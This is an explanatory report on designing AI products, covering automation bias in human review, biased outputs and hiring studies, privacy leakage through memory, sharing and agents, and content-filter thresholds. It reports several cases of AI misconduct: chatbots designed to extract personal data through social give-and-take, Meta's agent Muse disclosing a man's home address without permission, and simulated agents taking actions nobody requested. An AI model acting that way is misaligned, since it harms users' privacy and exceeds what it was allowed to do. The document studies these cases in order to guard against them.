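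The person named as the decision-maker may contribute no judgment and only take the blame when something goes wrong. Elish (2019) calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human.

Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that health care provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups have an interest in the outcome, but they are right that a doctor can't test a model's error rate on her own. She can check whether a particular recommendation suits her patient if she has the time and the evidence.

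It therefore seems fair to hold people responsible for what they could have checked. Schwartz, for example, had time to look up the invented cases before he filed them. A pharmacist who has to approve 300 AI-drafted doses in an eight-hour shift has at most 96 seconds for each. If she misses a wrong dose, most of the fault lies with whoever set the quota.

Besides time, the pharmacist needs information that didn't come from the AI, such as the patient's record, or she can only check whether the draft sounds plausible. It helps if she forms her own view before she sees the suggestion. She also needs the authority to reject a draft, and rejecting one shouldn't take much longer than approving it. If approval takes one click and rejection requires a written explanation, the interface pushes her towards approval whatever the policy requires.

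A team can measure whether the pharmacist is actually checking the drafts. Suppose an audit finds that 50 of every 1,000 drafts contain a wrong dose, but the pharmacist changes only five. Even if every change is a correction, at least 45 errors reach patients. A low rate of changes alone doesn't prove negligence, because the drafts may be very good. To test the review directly, the team can plant known errors among the drafts, count how many the pharmacist catches, and remove the rest before they reach a patient.

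## Bias and the limits of interface measures

A pharmacist can catch a wrong dose by reading one draft, but she would probably miss a bias, because each draft can be reasonable on its own even when the assistant serves some patients worse than others overall.

### Three kinds of bias

Unequal treatment means a product gives different advice or decisions to people who differ only in a characteristic such as race or gender. A hiring tool does this if it ranks one of two equally qualified applicants lower because of his name.

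Stereotyped portrayal means that the output shows a group as a cliché. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025), an audit of image generators, found that Google's Nano-Banana-2 produced silver laptops when asked for pictures of laptops. When asked for laptops "for women", it produced rose gold laptops with floral decoration in all 20 images.

Unequal quality of service means a product works less well for some groups. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) describes research in which AI writing suggestions led Indian authors to write about Indian festivals and food in more generic or exoticized ways. The suggestions suited Western norms, so the tool was less useful to these writers.

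### Acceptable answers, unequal totals

Suppose 200 men and 200 women describe the same mild stomach pain to the health assistant. A doctor would accept either "see a doctor today" or "see a doctor this week" as advice. In this invented example, the assistant answers as follows:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Told to see a doctor today | 120 | 84 |
| Told to see a doctor this week | 80 | 116 |
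| Share told "today" | 60% | 42% |

A doctor would approve any of the 400 answers on its own. But women get the more urgent advice only 0.70 times as often as men (42 ÷ 60). In hiring, US employment regulators use a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign. The rule has no special authority in medicine, but a gap this large needs an explanation when the symptoms are identical.

A woman who was told to wait can't see the bias from her own answer. Even if ten men and ten women compared their answers, they would expect about six of the men and four of the women to have the urgent advice, a difference that could easily be chance. Finding the bias takes hundreds of answers and some way to know each user's gender.

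Many products don't collect demographic information such as gender. Denmark's largest job portal, Jobindex, stopped asking new job seekers for their gender in 2021 so that recruiters couldn't take it into account. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, therefore had to infer many people's gender from their first names to measure gender bias on the site.

### Four fixes from Google

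Google has tried several ways to keep bias out of what users see. Google Translate used to translate a Turkish sentence that could mean "he is a doctor" or "she is a doctor" as masculine, and the equivalent sentence about a nurse as feminine. In December 2018, *Reducing gender bias in Google Translate* (Kuczmarski, 2018) announced that the website would show both masculine and feminine translations for some gender-neutral words. Google Research's *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* lists the coverage as single words from English into French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish, and phrases and sentences from Turkish into English.

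Showing both feminine and masculine translations let users see that the model had been assigning a gender, and correct it. The difficulty was mostly in the engineering. VentureBeat reports that the original method was laborious to adapt to new languages and missed some sentences that should have had two translations. Google replaced it in 2020 and added four more language pairs. Showing every version also becomes unwieldy with longer texts, since a passage about three people of unstated gender has eight possible versions.

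Google applied a stricter fix to Gmail's Smart Compose, which suggests the rest of a sentence as the user types. Government Technology's *Question of the Day for 11282018* (2018) reports that a Google researcher wrote about meeting an investor and got the suggestion "Do you want to meet him?" The team tried several remedies, but none worked every time. Google therefore stopped the feature from suggesting any gendered pronouns, as Global News' *Google blocks gendered pronouns like 'her' or 'him'* reports.

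Gmail's block on gendered pronouns in Smart Compose affected fewer than 1% of suggestions, and users could still type the pronoun themselves, so they lost little in return for the feature never guessing someone's gender wrongly. But the model behind the feature was no less biased, and it could presumably still suggest other words that fit a stereotype. Gmail still offers Smart Compose by default, according to Google's *Use Smart Compose in Gmail*, though it is unclear whether the block remains.

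In 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné discovered that Google Photos had labeled pictures of Black people as gorillas, which was both a demeaning portrayal and a worse service for Black users. Google removed the label, but this also took away something users wanted, a way to find pictures of actual gorillas. The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas* (2023) reports a test eight years later in which the app still couldn't find them. It also failed to find baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans and monkeys, according to PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023). Apple's app found "gorilla" only where the word appeared in the picture, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape.

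The removal reliably prevented the insult, but it also stopped people from searching for a whole group of animals and did not improve how the software recognized Black faces. Google has since added a search powered by its Gemini models, and in March 2026 it announced a toggle for returning to the older search, according to Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026). It is unclear whether either version can now find a gorilla.

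Google's most drastic measure was to stop Gemini from generating images of people. In February 2024, users who asked for historical pictures got Nazi soldiers, American Founding Fathers and popes as people of color. Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini's ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity* describes the images as an overcorrection. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, acknowledged that some were inaccurate or even offensive and said Google had paused the feature, three weeks after launching it. The pause stopped the bad images immediately, but it also prevented users from generating ordinary pictures of people. Google began to restore the feature that August. The rose gold laptops show that Google's newer image models can still produce stereotypes.

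People quickly noticed the gorilla labels and the Nazi soldiers because anyone could see the mistake in a single picture. A user who saw only one picture of a rose gold laptop would have little reason to complain, because nothing in it is wrong.

### Hiring with a biased assistant

Companies often rely on a human reviewer to correct a biased AI. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works in *No Thoughts Just AI*, a University of Washington study of 528 people who screened job applicants.

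In each round, participants read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two applicants were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. Other people had rated these four work histories as about equally good. The fifth applicant was unqualified, to check that participants were paying attention. All the applicants were men, and their names and memberships of student or cultural groups indicated their race. Anyone who avoided the unqualified applicant therefore had to favor one racial group by two to one.

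Everyone did the first round without AI. In the other three rounds, they saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Wilson and colleagues based the moderate bias on how real language models had ranked similar résumés, and also tested the same amount of bias in the opposite direction. For high-status jobs, such as nurse practitioner or construction manager, the results were as follows:

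| AI recommendations | How often the AI favored White applicants | Chance that a participant chose mostly White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias towards non-White applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias towards non-White applicants | 0% | 9% |

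People without AI showed no clear preference, while people with a moderately biased AI reproduced its bias almost exactly. They resisted a little only when the bias was total. For low-status jobs, such as housekeeper or usher, people chose mostly the favored group about 85% of the time when the AI was severely biased in either direction.

People who doubted the AI were still influenced by it. Among participants who called the recommendations poor, a severe bias towards non-White applicants cut the chance of choosing mostly White applicants for a high-status job by about 45 percentage points. Those who said the recommendations weren't important to them mostly ignored a severe bias that matched the usual stereotype, but followed one that went against it. These breakdowns are exploratory, but they fit the lead author's comment, quoted by HR Dive, that people went along with bias "unless bias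 is obvious".

The experiment probably exaggerates how closely a careful recruiter would follow the AI. The qualified applicants were about equally good, so participants could save effort by following the recommendation without choosing a worse applicant. The participants were also members of the public with no stake in the result, and the researchers discarded the 15% of rounds in which they chose the unqualified applicant. Still, real recruiters often have to choose quickly between similar applicants, and small biases can decide who gets an interview.

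### What the association test changed

About half the participants took an implicit association test before screening résumés, and the rest took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly someone sorts words and pictures into pairs of categories, here racial groups and high or low status. Faster sorting of "White" with "high status" suggests the person associates the two. Some employers use such tests in training on unconscious bias.

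People who took the test before choosing made less stereotyped choices. Their preference for Black or Hispanic applicants was about 13% higher for high-status jobs. For Asian applicants, the change was in low-status jobs, where the preference for them was about 13% lower. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was, so both 13% figures are rough estimates.

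Wilson and colleagues suggest that the test could make people more resilient to biased AI, but their results only weakly support this. The test shifted choices between high-status and low-status jobs, but there was no clear evidence that it made people follow the AI less. If an AI already favored Black applicants for management jobs, the same shift would add to its bias. People's test scores didn't predict their choices, so a company shouldn't use the scores to decide who may screen applicants.

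### Recruiters who could look elsewhere

Real recruiters did better at Jobindex, where Kaya and Bogers studied 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, the recruiter saw 100 candidates recommended by an AI and could use that list or search the database instead. The search results hid names, photos and gender. Kaya and Bogers divided the rate at which women were chosen by the rate for men, so a ratio of 1 would mean equal rates.

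| Candidates | Ratio of women's rate to men's |
|---|---|
| The top of the AI's list, with no human review | 0.70 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| Contacted by recruiters who used the list | 0.85 |
| – of these, chosen from the list | 0.79 |
| – of these, found by searching afterwards | 0.88 |

The recruiters corrected part of the AI's skew, whereas the participants in Washington copied it. One likely reason is that the recruiters couldn't see whom they were favoring. They could also look beyond the AI's list, and they typically viewed about a hundred CVs for each vacancy. The two studies are only loosely comparable, though, because they measured different biases.

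Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together produce the fairest lists. This conclusion is less secure because recruiters chose when to use the AI. The AI's lists were already slightly more balanced for the vacancies where recruiters used it (0.71, against roughly 0.68 for the rest), which could explain much of the difference between 0.81 and 0.85.

The ratios also compare the chosen candidates with everyone in the database, qualified or not. If more vacancies were in mostly male fields, the ratio would fall below 1 even without unequal treatment. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because women were overrepresented among the people contacted in only 13 of 87 job categories.

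### Warnings, charts and extra pictures

A product could warn people that its recommendations may be biased. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 people who decided whether to parole prisoners described in realistic but partly artificial profiles. Participants made eight decisions alone, 16 with an AI's recommendation, and 32 with the recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The average gap between a person's accuracy for Black and White prisoners was 27 percentage points when they decided alone, 17 with the recommendation, and 11 with both the recommendation and the chart.

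Chance could also produce this apparent success for the chart. A gap measured over a few decisions is usually bigger than one measured over many, just as the share of heads usually strays further from half in ten coin tosses than in a thousand. Participants were right about 60% of the time. Someone with that accuracy and no bias would show an average gap of about 27 points over eight decisions, 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. These figures suggest that the unequal numbers of decisions mattered, although Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that they wouldn't.

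The chart didn't significantly change how often people agreed with the AI (57% with it, 59% without), and it lowered the system's usability score from 73 to 65 out of 100. Because the researchers generated the charts at random, the experiment couldn't show whether an accurate warning helps people reject biased advice.

Warnings also failed in a larger study of a different bias, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, in which 2,582 people wrote about political questions, some of them with slanted autocomplete suggestions. The attitudes of people who saw the suggestions moved towards the slant. The Transmitter reports that neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards made a difference, and that most people found the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". This may explain why warning them didn't help.

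Showing more outputs can help users notice bias. *MIRAGE* (2025) describes a tool that displays pictures from several image generators side by side. One user asked for "an intern working in the city of Pittsburgh" and at first noticed only that everyone was outdoors. After seeing the other models' pictures, the user noticed that darker-skinned workers wore construction clothes while lighter-skinned ones wore office clothes. Only five people tried the tool, and they were looking for bias. Someone who just wants a picture for a slide may pick the first one that fits without comparing the others.

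Staff can look at totals instead. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers a dashboard that showed how a job-matching algorithm treated different groups. Each participant chose a characteristic, and 42 of the 70 correctly named the group that the algorithm treated worst on it. Participants understood the measures poorly, with a median score of 43%. Their scores didn't predict whether they found the right group, but spending longer on the task did. A dashboard like this can help a company notice a problem, but the people who notice it may not understand it well enough to decide what to change.

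### What testing can fix and what the screen can add

*BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in workplace advice from language models, argues that organizations should evaluate such advice before they deploy it. Evaluation before deployment is the better place to start with unequal treatment. The health assistant's builders can send it thousands of pairs of questions that differ only in a sign of the user's gender or ethnicity, then compare the totals for each group. They should vary the writing style as well as the stated identity, since chatbots can infer ethnicity from style alone.

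Tests can also miss bias. *Could you be wrong* (2025) summarizes research in which most current models passed direct tests of bias but still made stereotyped associations when asked to pair words. A team that asked the assistant whether women's pain matters as much as men's would learn very little about how it triages women. Some biased products will also reach the public whatever careful companies do. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* calls it "simply naive" to expect safeguards in every system, and concludes that researchers also need to reduce the effect on users.

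An interface helps most by showing alternative answers, but only when the user knows which one is right. For example, someone translating a sentence about her doctor can choose between the masculine and feminine versions because she knows whether the doctor is a woman. If someone with stomach pain asks whether to seek care today or wait, showing her both answers would leave her with no advice, because she doesn't know which is right.

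For decisions about other people, the order of the screens may matter more than any warning. The participants in Washington chose evenly before they saw biased recommendations. A hiring product could therefore hide candidates' names and ask recruiters to choose before it shows the AI's recommendations. Nobody has shown that this prevents the AI's bias from spreading, and recruiters' own biases would also need checking.

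Microsoft relies on user reports as well as testing to deal with biased output. Reports work best for outputs that are offensive by themselves, like the gorilla label. They can also help reveal a pattern if staff follow up each one with tests. If a user complains about one rose gold laptop, the team can generate a hundred more laptops and count the colors.

An appeal matters most to third parties such as job applicants, who never see the AI's recommendation. A rejected applicant needs to know that the company used AI and how to ask for another decision. The person who reviews the appeal shouldn't see the original recommendation, or she may repeat it. The company should compare appeal results by group. If reviewers reverse 20% of the rejections that women appeal and 5% of those that men appeal, the company has good reason to test the screening tool again, even though the people who appealed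 may not be typical.

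## Consent, memory and sharing controls against privacy leakage

Even if the health assistant gave every group of patients the same correct advice, it could still harm them by revealing what they asked. The pregnant woman has to mention her pregnancy to get a safe dose, and she may not want her employer, her family or the public to find out.

### How personal information gets out

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks*, provide names for most of what can go wrong. They started from a well-known legal classification of privacy violations from 2006 and revised it to fit 321 incidents from the AIAAIC Repository. The result has 12 categories, and they judged that AI had created or worsened the problem in 298 of the incidents. Six of the categories match the main routes by which information could leak from the health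 assistant:

| Route | Example | Lee and colleagues' category | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user discloses it | She pastes in a clinic letter with her address on it | Surveillance: recording what someone does | Warning or redaction before sending, temporary chat |
| The system remembers it | It combines her pregnancy, job and address | Aggregation: combining facts to infer more | Memory she can see and edit |
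| The company trains on it | Her chat becomes training data | Secondary use: a new purpose without consent | Training opt-out |
| The model repeats it | A stranger's prompt brings up her address | Insecurity: careless protection of data | Removal of personal data before training |
| An agent passes it on | It mentions the pregnancy while moving a work meeting | Disclosure: improper sharing | Permission prompt, limited access |
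| A sharing feature publishes it | A link meant for her sister turns up in Google | Increased accessibility: more people can reach the data | Private default |

Another category, exclusion, is the failure to give people notice and control over how a company uses their data. A settings page addresses this category most directly.

Surveillance was the largest category, with 150 incidents, but 102 of those involved cameras, microphones and other sensors, so the incident counts don't show which route of privacy leakage matters most for a chatbot.

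Interface measures are least effective once a model has learned personal details. Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot trained on real text conversations, revealed the names and home addresses of people whose messages were in its training data. An on-screen warning would not have reached those people, because only the person chatting with the bot would have seen it.

### Warnings before the message goes out

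People rarely think about privacy while trying to get something done. Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, gave ten computer science students everyday tasks, such as sorting emails and searching a lease, in a copy of ChatGPT's interface. The documents contained personal details, and the researchers didn't mention privacy. None of the students disguised any details or opened the privacy settings. One left out a few details at first but not in later tasks.

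In a second session, a panel opened whenever a student tried to send a name, a street or email address, a phone number, a date of birth or a Social Security number. It offered to remove each item, replace it with a fake one or, for addresses and birth dates, make it vaguer. Of the nine students who tried to send such details, three disguised everything the panel flagged, five disguised some of it and one sent it all unchanged.

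The panel was designed to ignore health and financial details. Only one student looked for them. Four others noticed them, or suspected the panel had missed something, but did nothing. A redaction tool therefore has the same weakness as red shading on uncertain words, because people may assume that unmarked text is fine.

The study was small, every student saw the panel second, and the details weren't the students' own. It shows that people can use such a panel, but not that a patient would still read it after a year.

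Redaction would work well for the clinic letter, because the assistant doesn't need an address to answer a question about a dose. Redaction can't hide the pregnancy, because the answer depends on it. It also can't remove every clue. *Beyond PII* (2025) notes that a favorite restaurant or some workplace jargon may be enough for a model to guess someone's age, location or job.

The assistant's own questions can also draw out personal information. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 real ChatGPT conversations and found that some users revealed more and more at the chatbot's request. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) found that chatbots designed to extract personal details were most effective when they used social give-and-take, which also made users less aware of the risk. The health assistant should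 therefore ask only for what it needs to answer the question. It has a good reason to ask how many weeks pregnant she is, but not to ask for her surname.

When an answer requires personal details, the user can share them in a temporary chat, which the product keeps out of the user's history and memory. But the user has to remember to start one. In *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026), three students mentioned temporary chats as a way they already protected themselves, and two mentioned deleting their history. The assistant could offer to make a chat temporary as soon as someone raises a sensitive subject.

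### Memory that users can see

Zaman and Hoque found that ChatGPT saved more than 95% of its memories without any detectable request. They contrast this with OpenAI's help page from about February 2026, which tells users "You're in control of what ChatGPT remembers". *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) reports a similar share, 96%, but notes that OpenAI's documentation also says ChatGPT may save useful details "without you needing to ask". OpenAI therefore did disclose the practice, but most users have presumably never opened the page that mentions it.

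Users don't always mind when an assistant saves information without being asked. In a study by Nezhad and colleagues, seven of the ten students preferred to keep memory on because it saved effort or seemed to improve the answers. Only two turned it off, and both were unsure what that would do. Turning memory off for everyone could also make a health assistant more dangerous, since it might forget that a user is pregnant and recommend a drug that harms the fetus.

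Visible memory is a better compromise. The people interviewed for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) found it hard to tell how a chatbot created memories, and some didn't know they could manage them. They wanted to edit entries directly and set them to expire. When the assistant saves the pregnancy, it could show the exact entry in the chat, with buttons to change it, delete it or keep it only until the due date. The delete button also has to be easy to find later, because a woman who miscarries shouldn't have to search a settings menu to stop the assistant mentioning a baby.

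### Opting out of training

In August 2023, Zhang and colleagues interviewed 19 ChatGPT users. None had found the hidden form that let them opt out of training and keep their chat history. Fourteen had never heard that they could opt out at all, and five were reluctant or refused to use the easier switch in the settings because it turned off their history. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the form as a task that no participant could accomplish, which is slightly stronger than the original finding that people only failed to find it.

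ChatGPT later separated the two choices. Nezhad and colleagues' copy of its fall 2024 interface has the training opt-out and memory on separate settings tabs. But according to their January 2026 paper, ChatGPT still trains on people's chats by default, so anyone who objects has to find the opt-out.

Making the controls easy to see helps people use them. None of the ten students used either control in the first session. When the panel displayed shortcuts to both, eight explored them and four opted out of training. One of the four also turned off memory and then stopped disguising personal details. This would be a mistake if he thought the settings protected him from every use of his data, because opting out of training doesn't stop a company from storing a chat or using it for something else. Meta, for example, may use people's interactions with its AI to personalize ads, depending on where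 they live.

It would be better not to train on health questions unless the user opts in, because opting out later doesn't remove what a model has already learned from a chat. The company would get less data, but perhaps still some, since many of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed were happy to help improve the system.

### The checkbox that put chats in Google

In mid-2025, a ChatGPT user who shared a conversation saw a box titled "Public link created", with a link to copy and an unchecked box labeled "Make this chat discoverable". Smaller text underneath read "Allows it to be shown in web searches". At the end of July, Fast Company found more than 4,500 shared conversations through Google, some of which included names and locations. OpenAI first replied that chats appeared in Google only if users had explicitly chosen to allow it, as reported in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Users May Be Inadvertently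 Sharing Conversations in Search Results*. Within days it removed the option, and its security chief said the feature had made it too easy to share things by accident.

Both statements can be true, because a person can tick a box without knowing what it does. Willison (2025), a software developer, writes in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy preferences* that users had to understand that a link can be open to anyone who has it and still be impossible to find, and that "web searches" meant Google, not a search inside ChatGPT. He adds that many people click through boxes without reading them, and that others may have assumed the option couldn't mean Google because hardly anyone would want that. This is his interpretation and not a test with users, but it explains why a plainly labeled box could still mislead people.

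The number of chats made searchable by accident is unknown. A researcher collected nearly 100,000 of the searchable ChatGPT chats, according to 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google*. They included confidential contracts and discussions of relationship problems, but also many requests for LinkedIn posts, which people may not have minded sharing.

OpenAI removed the checkbox, but it could not remove every copy of the conversations. Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) reports that 110,000 conversations remained in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, after OpenAI cleared nearly 50,000 from Google.

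Removing the checkbox doesn't make a public link private, either. In July 2026, shared conversations with Anthropic's Claude turned up in Google, some reportedly with home addresses and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's reply that it doesn't give search engines lists of chats and that nobody can guess the links. But once someone posts a link in public, a search engine can find it. A safer sharing feature would let only named people open the conversation, tell search engines not to list it and close the link after a week or so. The woman's sister would have to sign in, a small inconvenience for keeping the pregnancy out of Google.

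### Meta AI's public feed

Meta launched its AI app in April 2025 with a public feed called Discover, where people could see how others used the assistant. Meta told users their conversations were "not public unless you choose to share them to the feed". To post one, a user tapped Share and then confirmed. Android Authority's *Meta AI's public feed is a gold mine of accidental oversharing* (2025) reports that some people seemed to think the Share button saved a chat privately. The feed filled with medical questions, legal problems and confessions. One man added "keep this private" to posts that were already public, according to Engadget's *Meta warns users to 'avoid sharing personal or sensitive information'*.

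Meta said it made sharing take several steps to add some friction, but extra steps don't help users who don't realize they are posting publicly. Users had little reason to expect a public feed, because other chatbots didn't have one.

Meta made the warning stronger before it changed the feature:

- In June 2025, it added a notice that posts were "public and visible to everyone", which seemed to appear only the first time someone shared.
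- It then made a warning screen mandatory, but only briefly, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Meta: Help Users Stop Accidentally Sharing Private AI Chats* (2025), a petition with more than 10,000 signatures.
- In September 2025, it launched Vibes, a feed for AI-generated videos. Gánem (2025), in *Meta Launches Short-Form AI-Generated Video Feed*, reports that it would replace Discover.

Under Meta's current instructions, people can post only AI-generated videos to the feed, so they are blocked from publishing a text conversation there. Meta may have made the change to create a video product rather than to protect privacy, but it prevents this kind of accident more reliably than either warning could.

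### Agents that ask for permission

An agent can leak information without the user sharing anything. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) cites a report that Meta's agent Muse gave out a man's home address without permission and sent a buyer to his house. The usual safeguard is to make the agent ask for permission first.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested three ways of asking users for permission on 113 people who didn't work in software. Each person supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or denied every action. Another reviewed only the actions a model had flagged. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and opening private data.

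| Who decides when to ask | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | People who let the agent read private messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: the agent always asks | 18.0 | 59.6% | 12 of 34 (35%) |
| A model | 10.0 | 53.9% | 19 of 44 (43%) |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 19 of 35 (54%) |

The rules gave the weakest protection because people mostly chose "ask" (114 of 140 rules) and then said yes when asked. The ten people who chose "never" for private data were fully protected from both attempts to read it. People felt about equally in control under all three designs, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference. But the agent wasn't handling anyone's real messages, and people may be more careful with their own.

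Asking about everything did best here, but the test involved 18 prompts in about ten minutes, and a working day could involve hundreds. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents and users' files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without any prompts. The researchers blame this on prompts that are too frequent and too uninformative.

In Yan's simulation, none of the requested tasks needed private data, so a default of "never" would have stopped both intrusions without blocking any task. The right setting is less clear for real tasks. *PrivacySIM* (2026) describes a study of 203 Americans in which the same person would share a type of data, such as location, with one app but not another. An agent could start with no access to private messages and request it for a single task, stating what it would read and who would see the result.

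### When a default beats a notice

A notice is a poor safeguard when very few people want the risky option. Suppose a million people share a chat and 1,000 of them want it to appear in Google search results. If just 1% of the others tick the box by mistake, the product publishes about ten chats by accident for every one published intentionally. Even if clearer wording cut the mistakes to one in a thousand, accidental publications would still be about as common as intended ones. Removing the option would inconvenience the 1,000 very little, because they can post the text on a website themselves.

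Defaults also work better than warnings when a mistake is permanent, as with the chats in the Wayback Machine, or when the information belongs to someone else. Zhang and colleagues found that people gave ChatGPT other people's details as well as their own. A doctor whose phone number is on the clinic letter never sees the warning, and the patient may care less about it than the doctor would.

Notices are more useful when only the user knows what is appropriate. Software can't easily tell whether a summary needs the names in an email, or whether a user wants the assistant to remember her pregnancy. A strict block would often be wrong in these cases, and the user can correct a bad choice about memory if she can see the entry.

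### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character.AI, a chatbot company already under scrutiny over child safety, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026 and planned to sell its assets. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) notes that the company keeps every chat on its servers, including those that lasted for months.

*Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) describes the early dispute over whether to appoint a privacy ombudsman. A Justice Department official, 39 states and Washington, D.C. asked the court to appoint one to advise on whether the company could sell user data and on what terms. The company argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. On October 30, the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but didn't require one.

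In November, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale of Character.AI users' chats. They said the company had promised users it would never sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*). The chats up for auction on December 1 included those of 2.1 million minors.

No warning or consent screen could have prevented this dispute. If the attorneys general are right about the promise, it would have falsely reassured users who read it. A redaction panel might have removed some names, but it would have left the confessions. A delete button would have protected only users who pressed it in time, and only if the company erased the data.

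The builders of a health assistant should decide whether to store chats, and for how long, before they write a consent screen, because a chat they erase after 30 days can't be sold in a bankruptcy five years later. Patients who want a longer record could save one on their own phones.

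## Hard blocks and partial answers for dangerous or abusive content

A warning or consent screen helps users who want to avoid doing harm, but it won't stop someone who wants a naked picture of a classmate or instructions for poisoning a relative. For requests like these, a product can use a hard block, which the user can't override, or a partial answer, which contains only the safe part of what the user asked for. Both measures affect people with harmless reasons for asking, so a team has to decide how many of them it is willing to turn away.

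### How a content filter works

When companies run AI models on Microsoft's cloud service, classification models check both the user's prompt and the AI model's reply, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The classifiers look for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate each as safe, low, medium or high. The service blocks the prompt or reply if the rating reaches a threshold.

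Microsoft defines the levels with descriptions and sample sentences. For violence in text, they include the following:

| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Safe | Hunting, history, and figures of speech such as "You are the bomb" |
| Low | Violent scenes in fiction, and personal experiences of violence |
| Medium | Threats, and instructions for a violent act against a person |
| High | Terrorist propaganda, and plans for attacks on people |

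These levels grade what a text contains, not how badly it could hurt someone. An answer that gives a dose of labetalol five times too high would probably count as safe, because it contains no hate, sex, violence or self-harm. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* lists an optional check for replies that don't match their source documents, but the check is off by default.

When the filter blocks a prompt or a reply, the user sees whatever message the app's developer has prepared. The developer's software gets an error if the prompt was blocked, and usually gets no text if a finished reply was blocked. If the app displays a reply while the model is still writing it, the text stops where the filter detects a problem. An answer about an overdose might break off just before the advice to call an ambulance, so the health assistant should wait to display a reply until all of it has passed the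 filter.

The block can also fail without the user noticing. If the filter is down or too slow, the service sends the reply unfiltered and records the failure in data that only the developer's software receives. For the most dangerous categories, it would be safer for the app to withhold the reply until the filter works again.

Microsoft can also check what an agent sends to other software and what it gets back. An agent's own filter settings replace those of the underlying model, so if a team sets a strict filter on the model and a loose one on the agent, only the loose one applies.

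### Which levels each threshold stops

The configuration document sets out what each threshold does:

| Threshold | Stops | Lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low, medium and high | Safe |
| Medium (the default) | Medium and high | Safe and low |
| High | High | Safe, low and medium |

Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off. Microsoft's separate list of default policies also gives the medium threshold for all four categories, for both prompts and replies. In at least one exception, image models that customers deploy through what Microsoft calls a serverless API start at the low threshold, which is stricter.

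As of June 2026, Microsoft's page on severity levels labelled the low threshold "least restrictive" and the high one "most restrictive". These labels are backwards, because by the page's own description the low threshold flags everything from low severity upwards, while the high threshold flags only the worst content. The configuration document correctly describes blocking content at all three severity levels as the strictest setting.

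The mistake may come from a second, opposite scale, on which a higher setting blocks more. In Microsoft's training exercise *Apply content filters to prevent the output of harmful content*, students make the filter stricter by choosing the "Highest blocking level". Kumar (2025), in *Azure AI Foundry content filtering documentation does not match content filtering UI*, describes spending four hours with Microsoft's support staff, who recommended the high setting to let more content through. It blocked more instead, and he went back to low.

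That is one customer's experience, and Microsoft may have changed the screen since. But a team that confuses the two scales could set the loosest filter when it wanted the strictest. With a high severity threshold, even instructions for a violent act against a person could get through, because Microsoft rates them as medium. The team should send the filter a few examples of known severity and see which it blocks.

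### What a stricter threshold costs

Suppose the health assistant gets 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked (of 100) | Harmless requests blocked (of 99,900) | Share of blocked requests that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 50 | 44% |
| Medium | 80 | 500 | 14% |
| Low | 95 | 4,000 | 2% |

At the medium threshold, the filter blocks only about 0.5% of harmless requests. Even so, about six out of seven requests it blocks are harmless, because harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones.

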